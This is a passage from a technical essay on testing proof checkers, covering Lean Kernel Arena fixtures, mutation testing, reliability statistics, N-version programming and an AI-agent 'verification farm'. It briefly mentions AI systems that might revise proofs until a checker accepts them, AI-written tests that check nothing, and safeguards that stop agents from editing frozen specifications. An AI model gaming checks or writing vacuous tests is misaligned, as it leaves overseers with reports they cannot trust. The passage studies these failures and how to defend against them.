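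The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* shows that a checker's description can be unreliable. This checker, written in a language designed for AI agents, passes the whole tutorial, and its description calls it "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepted two of the invalid proofs.

### Three of the Arena's fixtures

When a Lean file defines a data type, it also lists the rules for computing with that type. For whole numbers, the rules define a function by its value at 0 and a way to get from its value at n to its value at n + 1.

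The fixture nat-rec-rules contains a false rule, under which the value at n + 1 is always the value at 0. A correct checker works out the rules from the definition of the type and compares them with the rules in the file. The fixture targets checkers that instead compare the file's rules with themselves, which can't fail. The false rule is dangerous because checkers use fast built-in arithmetic for particular numbers and the file's rules for an unknown number n. The two methods then disagree, and the file turns the disagreement into a proof of False. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* reports that nanoda accepted this file until its developer fixed the checker.

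The fixture nested-unused-param comes from the Collatz "disproof", in which the official kernel never checked one of the expressions it was given. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* explains that the nonsense expression in the file is only the payload. The fixture tests the rule that a checker must examine every expression it is given, even one that disappears during processing. Stating the missing check like this is a good way to turn an attack into a fixture. In late November, four months after the official kernel's repair, the checker metalean-fast still accepted the file.

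The fixture rec-missing-ih exploits the defect in the kernel's cache of past comparisons. The kernel builds the rules for a data type in more than one pass. In this file, two of the passes get different results for the same comparison, so the finished rule expects four inputs but receives three. The missing input is the function's previous value, called the induction hypothesis, or "ih". The mismatch leads to a proof of False.

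The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* lists three releases of the official kernel that accepted this file (v4.28.0, v4.29.1 and v4.33.0), as well as the test build of 1 August 2026. Rechecking the exported file with one of those kernels didn't catch the error, because the kernel rebuilt the same broken rule. Other checkers that independently built the rules rejected it. The 49 must-reject tests of June included neither this file nor nested-unused-param, so a kernel with either defect lost no points for it.

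Rec-missing-ih also has a limitation common to fixtures made from attacks. It exposes the defect only because certain internal hashes happen to match, and the affected kernels rejected it when one didn't. A harmless change to the kernel could have made it reject the file while the defect remained. A kernel developer should also test the rule directly, by checking that the same comparison gives the same answer at every stage.

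Breitner reported in February that a full run took six hours on a weak machine, so full runs happened only when something important had changed. But all 97 must-reject files and 140 of the must-accept files fit in an 8.4-megabyte download, and a developer can run these after every change and leave the huge libraries for releases. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds* warns that results are comparable only within one round, because the checkers, the tests and Lean itself all change between rounds. An unchanged checker's score can therefore fall because somebody added a fixture.

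### Testing the fixtures with mutants

A fixture set needs testing too, because its tests may all pass even when the component contains an error. Mutation testing checks for this. A developer makes copies of the component, called mutants, each with one deliberate error, and runs the fixtures on every copy. A mutant is *killed* if at least one fixture gives the wrong result and *survives* if none does. If it survives, someone has to find out whether the set lacks a fixture or the change makes no difference to any verdict.

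The first mutants come from the list of rules in step 1. Each mutant removes the code that enforces one rule, to test whether the matching must-reject case is then accepted. Programs that always accept or always reject are also useful, and the Arena has run both as dummy checkers. An old release with a known defect can serve as a mutant too. Kernel v4.28.0, for example, accepts both nested-unused-param and rec-missing-ih, which confirms that these files can detect the defects they were written for.

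Philipp's project provides the clearest example of what this method can reveal. It concerns the parser for queries about bits and floating-point numbers, the one without a second version. An independent review found no error in how the parser translates operations, and the tests written by the AI agents all passed. But 15 of 18 mutants targeted at this parser survived those tests. Three of the survivors were unsound, meaning that they could lead the pipeline to certify something false:

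- one swapped "greater than" and "greater than or equal to";
- one confused two kinds of equality, which treat 0 and −0 differently;
- one read "round toward zero" as "round to the nearest number", the only kind of rounding the pipeline supports, when it should have led to a refusal.

A small pair of fixtures would catch the first of these. The must-accept file requires x > 1 and x = 1, which is impossible. The must-reject file requires x ≥ 1 and x = 1, which x = 1 satisfies. A parser that reads "≥" as ">" turns both files into impossible problems, so the pipeline would wrongly certify the second one too.

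The project added 101 tests, which killed all 18 mutants. That is a big improvement, but the agents wrote the tests after seeing the mutants, so a perfect score was to be expected. New mutants made by someone who hadn't read the tests would give a better estimate of what the set still misses. Philipp also ran a much larger campaign on verified code, using proofs instead of tests to detect the errors. The section "How to shrink what must be believed" covers it.

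### How fixture sets fail

A test can pass without checking anything. Philipp planted seven such tests to see whether the project's safeguards would stop them, and all seven got through. They included a skipped test, an empty one, an assertion that is always true, a file compared with itself, and a comparison followed by a command that hid its failure. An automatic check now recognises these forms, but not a test that runs properly and never reaches the code it was meant to test. In another case, an agent found that its comparison had compared no files because the file names were wrong. Developers can avoid much of this by making every new test fail once, on a mutant, before they rely on it.

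A component can reject a bad fixture for the wrong reason. In June, sonanoda scored 49 out of 49 on the must-reject tests. Its log shows that it rejected one file, large-elim-param, because the header lacked a field that its parser expected. It never reached the false proof inside, so that point was not evidence about its logic. A paired must-accept file in the same format would have exposed the problem, because sonanoda would have rejected that as well. Logging the reason for each rejection also helps, if someone reads the logs.

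Some of Lean's tests compile a program, run it and compare its output with a stored file, according to Lean's *Test Suite*. These tests are good for detecting changes. But when a change breaks many of them at once, developers may be tempted to replace the stored files with the new output without checking it. The tests will then pass even if that output is wrong. Lean's *Fixing Tests*, an old note for developers, warns against copying the new output blindly for this reason.

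A set needs must-reject cases to catch components like the model judges that accepted every altered file, and must-accept cases to catch components like the AI-written graders that rejected every solution. Even a checker with a soundness proof needs must-accept cases, because a sound checker can still reject valid certificates. The only evidence that Philipp's proved checker for yes-or-no formulas accepts valid certificates is 14 worked examples and the project's benchmarks.

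*The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) avoids several of these mistakes. It describes a program that checks changes to the stored memory and beliefs of a long-lived AI agent, and decides whether somebody authorised each change and whether evidence supports it. The program judges each change valid, invalid or, if required evidence is missing, indeterminate. The fixtures include 480 with a single fault each, so He and Yu could switch off one check at a time and see which faults got through. They also tried simpler methods on the same fixtures. One of these, which measures how much of the old memory survives, accepted every case in the main set, including the invalid and indeterminate ones.

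The full program matched the expected answer on all 1,152 fixtures in the final test. The fixture generator produced those answers by applying He and Yu's own written policy, so the result shows that the program follows the policy on these cases, not that the policy is right. The final test used different agents from those used in development, but the same generator and the same 24 kinds of change. He and Yu therefore added cases outside those kinds, such as an agent that invents past conversations to gain more trust.

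He and Yu call their tests "bounded regression evidence, not a proof of semantic soundness". They also prove a soundness theorem, but it assumes that each check is correct, and they state that no amount of agreement with fixtures can establish this.

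## What a passed fixture set shows, in numbers

A tester who uses a fixture set to draw conclusions about untested inputs must assume something about the program, and most testers never write that assumption down.

### The assumption behind a passed test

Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, made the assumption part of the test. Their scheme is:

*hypotheses + success on the test set ⇒ correctness*

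The hypotheses are statements about the program under test, and a wrong program that passes must violate at least one of them. Stronger hypotheses allow smaller test sets, from testing every input with almost no hypothesis to assuming the program is correct and running no tests. Passing a fixture set therefore replaces the belief that the component is right on every input with the belief that, if it is right on these inputs, it is right on all similar ones. It is hard to determine which inputs count as similar.

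The most common version is the *uniformity hypothesis*, the assumption that if a property holds for one value in a class, it holds for the whole class. Bernot and colleagues concede that this may seem unreasonable, but they say it only makes explicit what testers often assume. For example, a developer who tests a DIMACS parser on variable 8 assumes that variable 10 will work too. This can go wrong when the class is too broad. The proof checker drat-trim reads 10 correctly but reads 010 as 8, so numbers with a leading zero are a separate class, and each class needs its own fixture.

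Bernot and colleagues find such classes by splitting the specification into cases. In one of their examples, a list is sorted if its first element is no larger than its second and the rest of the list is sorted. Each condition can be true or false, so they test four kinds of list instead of one. Their software automates much of this, but it can find only distinctions that are in the specification. If a specification of DIMACS did not treat leading zeros separately, the method would produce no fixture for them.

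A program can also behave differently in cases that its testers treat as the same. The same paper describes a faulty stack, a store that returns the last item put in. It keeps a hidden counter and gives a wrong answer only when exactly one item has gone in since the last removal. Testers usually compare two stacks by reading their heights and taking items off one at a time, which never triggers the fault, though someone who read the code would find it.

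A beam that holds 20 tonnes will also hold 15. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software has no such continuity, because it fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events and not under excessive load. A uniformity hypothesis about software therefore needs its own justification, such as an inspection showing that the code treats the inputs in question alike.

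### Testing every input

A function of two 8-bit numbers has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all in well under a second. If every answer is right, nobody has to assume anything about untried inputs. Gaudel notes in *Testing can be formal, too* that even an exhaustive test needs some minimal hypotheses about the program. Here, the function must depend only on its two arguments, unlike the stack with its hidden counter. The expected answers must also be right.

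Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical as inputs grow. At a million tests a second, testing a function of one 32-bit number takes 72 minutes, and testing a function of two takes about 585,000 years. A proof checker cannot be tested exhaustively because it accepts files of any length.

Some trusted parts are small enough to test on every input, though. The code that prints a verdict has only two inputs, "accepted" and "rejected". Running both would have exposed the damaged copy of Philipp's checker that printed "verified" after every rejection.

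### Testing every small input

When there are too many inputs to try, a tester can try every input up to some size. Daniel Jackson's *small-scope hypothesis* is that most errors show up in some small case. It is weaker than the *regularity hypothesis* of Bernot and colleagues, which is that a program that is correct up to a certain size is correct at every size.

Jackson's *Alloy* describes a language in which engineers write a software design as logical constraints. Its analysis tool searches every case within a chosen limit for one that breaks a property. In *Larger scope to make sure?*, a thread on the Alloy user forum, one user suggests a limit of three to five objects of each kind, beyond which a counterexample is "highly unlikely (but not impossible)". Users keep the limit low because the number of cases grows rapidly as the limit rises.

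The best evidence comes from *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, by Marinov, Andoni and colleagues. They made between 205 and 297 mutants of each of ten Java data structures, such as search trees and heaps, then ran every valid input up to a size of five or seven, depending on the structure. The tests killed more than 90% of the mutants for eight structures and about 89% and 90% for the other two. Some surviving mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. Every survivor the researchers inspected was of this kind for one of the two lowest-scoring structures, but they could not be sure whether this was true for the other.

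The study also shows that a tester can easily stop too soon. One mutant changed a loop in the code for removing an item from a tree. Trees of up to four nodes exercised all of that code, and the mutant handled every tree correctly, but it ran forever on a tree with five nodes. For one structure, however, raising the size limit from four to five increased the number of inputs from 18,280 to 1,246,380 and killed no more mutants.

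Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, repeated the experiment with programs that consist of logical rules. A rather small limit on input size was often enough to catch every mutant. They also proved that no general procedure can decide whether passing all inputs up to a given size implies that a program is correct, even for a very simple class of rule programs. The hypothesis is therefore an empirical regularity and cannot become a general theorem, though there are exceptions for restricted classes. Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* sketches a theorem that gives some formulas a threshold size, such that if no counterexample exists up to that size, none exists at all.

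For a proof checker, the hypothesis helps less than these results suggest. Some defects need a large input. The counter in Lean's runtime, for example, overflowed only on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Even small inputs can be too numerous to test exhaustively. Two checkers have wrongly accepted a must-reject file in the Lean Kernel Arena that is only 1.3 kilobytes long, but nobody could try every file of that length. A developer would have to enumerate something more structured, such as all data types with at most two constructors and two parameters.

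### Random tests and the 3/n bound

Random testing is the one method here that yields a failure rate. Suppose a component fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same mix. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were this high or higher, n passes in a row would happen at most one time in twenty, so a tester who sees n passes can say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. The 95% means that the method gives a false bound at most one time in twenty, not that this particular component has a 95% chance of being good.

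| Random tests, all passed | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 18 | 15% |
| 97 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

The second row is the number of must-reject files in the Arena. Even if those files were a random sample of invalid proofs, a checker that rejected them all might still accept 3% of invalid proofs.

People wrote the 97 fixtures to catch particular errors that somebody had found or imagined, and checker developers could study the files while repairing their programs. If all 97 tested the same rule, the other 96 would add little to the first. A well-chosen fixture often tests far more than a random one, because a randomly damaged proof usually fails for some uninteresting reason. But because the fixtures are not a random sample, passing them establishes only that this version of the checker rejects these 97 files, and no formula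 can turn that result into a failure rate.

Even truly random tests must draw on the same mix of inputs as the program will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. A certificate checker that passed 30,000 tests on one solver's output has no proven failure rate on another's. The count of passed tests also starts again from zero after every repair, because the repaired program is a different program. Littlewood and Strigini think that a bad repair could do unlimited damage, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure.

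Most seriously, the bound doesn't protect against someone looking for a failure. It shows that failing inputs are rare in ordinary use, but an attacker needs only one and can submit it repeatedly. Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture was a single file, and its rarity among Lean proofs was no protection. Rarity also doesn't protect against an AI system that keeps revising a proof until a checker accepts it.

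### A defect that one value triggers

Suppose that a component goes wrong for exactly one value of a 32-bit field. There are 4,294,967,296 values, so a random test has a chance of about 2.3 in ten billion of hitting the bad one. The probability that a million random tests find it is:

1 − (1 − 1/4,294,967,296)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.023%

If a defect appears for only one value of a 32-bit field, about two of 10,000 testers would find it by running a million random tests each. The others would correctly report that the failure rate is below three in a million. For a 95% chance of finding the defect, a tester needs nearly 13 billion random tests, three times as many as it takes to try every value once. Neither approach is feasible for a 64-bit field.

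Reading the code helps if the bad value appears in it, for example in a line that compares the field with a constant. A coverage tool would show that no test reached the code after it. But a missing check leaves no line to notice, as when Java accepted a pair of zeros as a valid signature. For rare triggers, one fixture written by a person who knows the rules can be more useful than billions of random tests.

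### Very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 examined what testing can show when a failure would kill people. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses a common aviation target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. That is an average of about ten billion hours between failures, so seeing one failure would take 1.14 million years of testing with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

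Developers normally repair a program as they test it, and Butler and Finelli tried to extrapolate from the improvement after each repair, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. They assumed that each repair cut the failure rate by a constant factor, and calculated how long it would take to find the last error that had to be removed. The answers ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. They also rejected combining several separately written versions, because nobody can show by testing that the versions fail independently.

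Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it on the evidence. An observer who begins with no knowledge and sees a program run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer therefore needs a billion hours of failure-free testing. They applied similar reasoning to a developer's track record. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next project still has a one in twelve chance of failing.

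Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one failure, even if it meets a target of one such failure in a billion hours.

Testing is more practical for a checker, which runs only occasionally. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that testing can show very high reliability in systems that are used rarely and tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, their aviation target needs 1.14 million years of testing for a program that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives an input a month. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below one in a billion verdicts takes three billion tests, which 500 computers could run in a week at a tenth of a second per test.

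The laboratory would lack three billion cases that resemble real use and have known answers. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisited their earlier paper. Faster computers had made very long test runs feasible, so the remaining doubts had shifted to matters such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges each answer can be trusted. Anyone who generates the cases automatically must also trust the generator.

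### What can be added to testing

According to Littlewood and Strigini, the limit on how much reliability can be demonstrated depends on the system and the evidence available. They said they had never set a fixed ceiling, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, although people often cite their 1993 paper for one. They also disagreed with engineers who conclude that probabilities should not be applied to design errors at all, arguing that without probabilities nobody can settle which engineering practices give more assurance. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

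One reply is to combine tests with evidence that the component has no defects at all, such as a machine-checked proof. Littlewood and Strigini said in 2011 that such evidence supports a *probability of perfection* and does not show any particular failure rate. A *conservative Bayesian* argument then assumes the worst about everything else. Let q be the probability, before testing, that the component never fails, and make no assumption about how often it fails otherwise. The most troublesome defect is one with a failure rate of about 1/n. A much more frequent defect would probably have shown up in n tests, and a much rarer one would hardly matter at the next use. After n random tests without a failure, this gives:

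probability that the next use fails ≤ (1 − q)/q × 1/(2.718 × n)

With q = 0.9 and n = 30,000, the result is about 1.4 in a million, compared with about 33 in a million for the observer who began with no knowledge and saw the same tests. The larger benefit is over the long run, because a component that has a 90% chance of being perfect has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however often people use it. This holds even when attackers choose the inputs, since they cannot find a failing input if none exists.

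The weak point is q, since somebody has to justify the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini argued that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation, and in 2011 they complained that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. One such case is the libcrux module that Cryspen's status file marked as fully verified although it contained a false lemma, but individual cases don't show how often this happens.

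Simplicity is another argument for a high q, and the main reason to keep proof kernels small. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. That judgment now looks out of date for proved checkers like con-leche, but it still holds for many other parts. Short programs can also be wrong, and estimating q from simplicity would require counting the errors in a large population of small, similar programs.

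The 3/n bound applies to planted faults in a way it does not apply to real defects, because a mutation tool can generate thousands of mutants and pick some at random. If a fixture set kills 300 randomly chosen mutants out of 300, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the mutants the tool can make would survive. The 18 out of 18 in Philipp's project would support a bound of only 15% even if those mutants had been drawn at random, which they were not.

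The number covers only the tool's mutants, and real errors may differ from them. Mutation tools introduce small errors, such as a wrong variable or "less than" in place of "less than or equal to". Testers rely on what Oetsch and colleagues call the coupling effect, the observation that tests that reveal simple errors also reveal many complex ones.

Missing checks are a harder problem because a mutation tool alters existing code and cannot remove a check that nobody wrote. Before its repair in July, Lean's kernel had no check on phantom parameters, and no ordinary mutant of it would have had one either. In the experiments by Marinov and colleagues, a mutant's output usually counted as wrong if it differed from the original program's output. By that standard, a fixture set could have killed every mutant of the unrepaired kernel without containing a file that exposed the defect.

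## How to shrink what must be believed: certificates, second implementations and frozen specifications

A component stays in the trusted computing base even if its fixtures kill every mutant. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro names three ways to prevent or correct mistakes in a proof assistant: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. Carneiro thinks testing helps least with soundness, since soundness bugs are rare and usually occur where the developer never imagined an error and so never wrote a test.

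| Method | What people can stop believing | What they have to believe instead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Nothing, though errors become less likely | That the expected answers are right |
| Second implementation | That either program is right on its own | That no input misleads both, and that everything they share is right |
| Formal verification | That the program's code is right | That the specification, the proof checker and the compiler are right |

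Certificates replace the solver in the trusted computing base with a checker small enough to test thoroughly, write twice or prove correct.

### A bug that a failed proof revealed

*Lean4Lean* describes the external checker lean4lean, which Carneiro wrote in Lean so that Lean could check proofs about it. It checks Mathlib and the libraries Mathlib depends on in about 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official kernel. Carneiro then set out to prove that the checker's main functions follow Lean's rules.

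One of these proofs could not be completed. Lean stores a number with every expression that shows whether the expression refers to variables from outside it, and the kernel skips some work if the number is zero. The number has a fixed size, so an expression with millions of nested levels could make it overflow. The code then printed an error message and continued with a default value of zero, which made the kernel skip work it needed to do. Carneiro worked backwards from the failed proof to a contradiction in Lean, and the developers fixed the bug. To find it by testing, someone would have had to think of trying such a deeply nested expression.

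The verification still uses an assumption about that number which is false in Lean's logic, although no expression that can occur exposes the contradiction. The work also uncovered a faulty lemma in Carneiro's 2019 thesis on Lean's logic, which turned some proved results back into conjectures. Lean's soundness doesn't depend on those results, but a complete proof about the checker does.

Lean4lean follows the official kernel closely, doing the same things in the same order, so a proof about lean4lean is also good evidence about the official kernel. Most of the oddities Carneiro found were in both programs. But this similarity also makes lean4lean a weak independent check on the kernel, as the Collatz defect showed. That defect involved data types, which the proofs did not yet cover.

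### Two checkers that fail together

Suppose the laboratory with the braking network accepts a certificate only when two checkers both accept it, and each checker wrongly accepts one invalid certificate in a thousand. The pair wrongly accepts one in a million, but only if the checkers' failures are unrelated. Under the same condition, if each checker wrongly accepts a share p of invalid certificates, the pair wrongly accepts p².

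In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, without discussing it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

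Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if the versions failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight versions failed together on each of two inputs.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can when a computer rounds. More than one version tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero but not for 180 degrees. About half of all the faults occurred in more than one version, and every shared fault that Knight and Leveson examined appeared in versions from both universities.

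Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why isolation is not enough. Some inputs are harder than others. Let d(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability d(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

probability that both fail = p² + variance of d

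Here p is the average of d. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so p² is almost always too optimistic. For example, suppose that 10% of programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and that no program fails on the rest. Then p is one in a thousand, but both programs fail on one input in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate p² predicts, though still a tenth of the failure rate of a single program.

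Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods. The variance becomes a covariance, which measures how far the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. If one method's hard inputs are easy for the other, the covariance can be negative, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent programs would. Even if the covariance isn't negative, Eckhardt and Lee's figure is the worst case, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. This is a reason to choose a second checker that works differently from the first, such as one that uses exact fractions where the first rounds.

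AI agents have made second implementations easy to produce but not independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 AI models writing in Python, Rust and Pascal.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27, by students | 48, by AI agents |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
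| Expected inputs with joint failures, if independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Actual inputs with joint failures | 1,255 | 429 |

Changing the language or the company behind the agent did not remove the problem. In 87 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was a geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a much smaller circle can cover the points if they are nearly in a line.

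Comparing angles caused trouble in both experiments. Knight and Leveson blamed the programmers' weak grasp of numerical computing and thought the specification was clear. Ron and colleagues, who gave the agents the same specification, trace some of the angle failures to an ambiguity in it. If they are right, adding more programmers would not prevent those failures, because all of them would work from the same ambiguous text.

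Extra versions still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, and the highest fell from 10,469 to 419.

However, adding voters makes a wrong result more likely on inputs that more than half of all possible programs would get wrong. A pipeline that accepts a claim only if every checker accepts it avoids this, since one sound checker is enough to stop a false claim. But such a pipeline also wrongly rejects more claims.

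The laboratory should not multiply the two checkers' error rates. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that independence between versions can't be assumed and that the level of dependence is hard to measure. The laboratory can safely claim that the pair is at least as sound as the better checker, and it can list what the two share, such as a parser, a library or a specification.

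### The compiler underneath

Two checkers can also share a compiler, the program that turns source code into a binary the computer can run. Ken Thompson explained the danger in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984. Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they build each new version with an older binary. Thompson described a compiler binary that added a secret way in when it compiled the Unix login program. When it compiled the compiler's own source code, it also put the code that did this into the new binary.

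The trap would survive every rebuild even if the source code of both programs were clean. Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code can protect against a program like this. A proof about a checker's source code cannot protect against it either, because the proof does not cover what the compiler does to that code.

David A. Wheeler's answer, *diverse double-compiling*, uses a second compiler. Suppose somebody suspects the binary of compiler A and has A's source code and an unrelated compiler, T. The test has three steps:

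1. Compile A's source code with T. The resulting binary differs from the suspect one, because T generates different machine code, but it should behave as A's source code prescribes.
2. Use that binary to compile A's source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect binary, byte by byte.

If the suspect binary matches its source code and came from compiling A with itself, the two files should be identical, because two programs with the same behaviour have compiled the same source code. A difference may come from a trap or from something harmless, such as a date stored in the file. If the files match, the suspect binary corresponds to its source code, unless T carries the same trap. T can be slow and have other bugs, as long as it compiles A correctly. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, and to a small Lisp compiler with a planted trap, which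 the comparison exposed.

A match does not show that the source code is right. A simpler test, in which two people build a program separately and compare the binaries, would miss Thompson's trap if both used the same compiler. Philipp's project compares binaries this way, but it also builds its two sets of checkers with unrelated compilers, so a bug in one compiler should affect only one set. Another option is a verified compiler. The checker cake_lpr has a proof that extends to its machine code, though Philipp's fastest checker, which relies on an ordinary compiler, is about eight times faster.

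### A verification farm

Philipp's project combines certificates, second implementations, proofs and frozen specifications in what the paper calls a verification farm. AI agents, nearly all of them running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every specification, proof and line of code. A person decides what to build and reviews the specifications, but nobody reviews the rest. Work on a checker goes roughly as follows:

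1. Agents write a specification in Isabelle. It defines what the formulas mean and when a certificate is valid. They also prove that a valid certificate exists only for a true claim.
2. The person checks that the specification expresses the intention, and other agents look for counterexamples. The farm then freezes it, so that software refuses any change by the agents who implement it. An agent that finds the specification unworkable can report the problem but not edit the file.
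3. Isabelle generates a slow *reference checker* from the definitions.
4. Separate agents write a fast checker in Rust. Verus proves it sound against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle definitions.
5. Another agent rebuilds everything from scratch and repeats every check, because an agent's evidence about its own work does not count.

Every certificate format has both kinds of checker, except the one for queries about bits and floating-point numbers, which has only the Isabelle kind. The specification that defines the meaning of Verus's internal language failed four of its six independent reviews.

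### One certificate, step by step

The farm accepts a solver's "no solution" only if a verified checker accepts the certificate. Its agents extended z3, the solver that Verus uses, to write a certificate with each such answer. Philipp gives an example with three conditions: a equals b, the property p holds for a, and p does not hold for b. Nothing can meet all three. In words, the certificate is:

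1. a = b (from the query).
2. p(a) is true (from the query).
3. "not p(b)" is true (from the query).
4. If "not p(b)" is true, then p(b) is false.
5. p(b) is false (from steps 3 and 4).
6. If a = b, then p(a) and p(b) are both true or both false.
7. If p(a) and p(b) are both true or both false, and p(a) is true, then p(b) is true.
8. Contradiction (from steps 1, 2, 6, 7 and 5).

The checker works backwards from the contradiction to find the steps it depends on, which here are all eight. It confirms that the query contains steps 1 to 3. Steps 4, 6 and 7 must each match a rule that the agents proved correct in Isabelle. For example, step 6 uses the rule that equal inputs give equal results. For step 8, the checker combines the listed steps in order. Step 1 gives a = b, so by step 6 p(a) and p(b) agree. Since p(a) is true by step 2, step 7 makes p(b) true, which contradicts step 5.

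Now suppose the third condition were about another value, c, and z3 still returned "no solution". Step 6 would then need a = c, which no condition supplies. The changed query has a solution, so the soundness proof guarantees that the checker will reject any certificate z3 writes. If z3 cannot justify a step, it writes a *hole*, which the checker always rejects.

### What the farm certified

The fast checkers create a circularity because Verus proved them sound, and Verus relies on z3, the kind of solver the farm was built to avoid trusting. The farm therefore collected every query that Verus sent to z3 while verifying 20 programs, including the three fast checkers, and certified the answers. Both checkers for such queries accepted 3,710 of the 3,726 answers, and the separate Isabelle checker for bits and floating-point numbers accepted the other 16. Every answer passed at least one checker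 that does not depend on Verus. The work took about as long as Verus's own run.

The checkers account for 3,533 of the queries. The other 193 came from 17 small examples, nine from an older tutorial of Philipp's and eight that an agent wrote to explore Verus's features. The perfect score therefore shows that the certificates cover the code the agents designed them for. Philipp says it does not predict how much of other people's code they would cover. Queries about text strings, for example, are reported as "not certified".

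A certified query can also misstate the claim about the program. The farm checks the last stage of Verus's translation from program to query, but not the earlier stages, known as the front end. Philipp knows of three front-end bugs in the version used, each of which lets Verus accept a false claim about an ordinary program. The farm would certify those results, because the queries have no solution. The farm's own checkers avoid the affected features, and the Isabelle checkers don't need Verus. Somebody who ran only a fast checker would lose the protection of the Isabelle checkers.

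To find out how much the proofs detect, an automatic tool made 500 mutants of the verified code in the three fast checkers and 14 of the examples. Eight did not compile. Verification rejected 396 of the other 492, or 80.5%, without running any tests. An agent then sorted the 96 that passed.

| Why the mutant survived | Number |
|---|---|
| It only rejects more than it should | 32 |
| It changes code whose output something else checks | 25 |
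| It changes an example with a weak or missing specification | 19 |
| It behaves like the original | 10 |
| It changes the code that delivers the verdict | 5 |
| It changes starting data that the specification leaves open | 5 |

The 32 mutants that reject too much survived because the specifications require only soundness. The five survivors in the verdict code were the most worrying, and six more mutants that the agents wrote by hand for that code also passed verification. After the agents extended the proof to cover the choice of verdict, verification rejected all 23 mutants of this kind. An agent sorted the mutants, mostly by reading the code, so the other numbers in the table are less certain than the 396.

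The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust for the fast checkers. The trusted part is much smaller.

| Trusted part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Specifications in Isabelle | 2,546 |
| Copies of the specifications for Verus | 2,538 |
| Parsers and supporting code for the Isabelle checkers | 5,649 |
| Unproved parser in one fast checker | 1,659 |
| Code in the fast checkers that handles input and output | 1,150 |
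| Tools that enforce the farm's rules | 1,357 |

A person reviews the first two rows, about 5,100 lines, and nobody reads the other 9,800. The Isabelle specification for the simplest format, which handles yes-or-no formulas, is only 26 lines long. The table leaves out Isabelle's kernel, the compilers and the Verus front end, so it measures only the trust that the farm adds to existing tools.

Comparing the verified checkers with other tools, and testing those tools directly, also revealed soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers. With its default settings, z3 gave wrong answers to some questions about finite sets. The solver clasp reported a solution as optimal when a better one existed, which could mislead anyone who uses it to find the cheapest safe configuration of a system. Philipp reported these defects on 18 November 2026. Within three days, the developers had fixed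 both defects reported in clasp and two of the three reported in z3.

### Attacks on the farm's own safeguards

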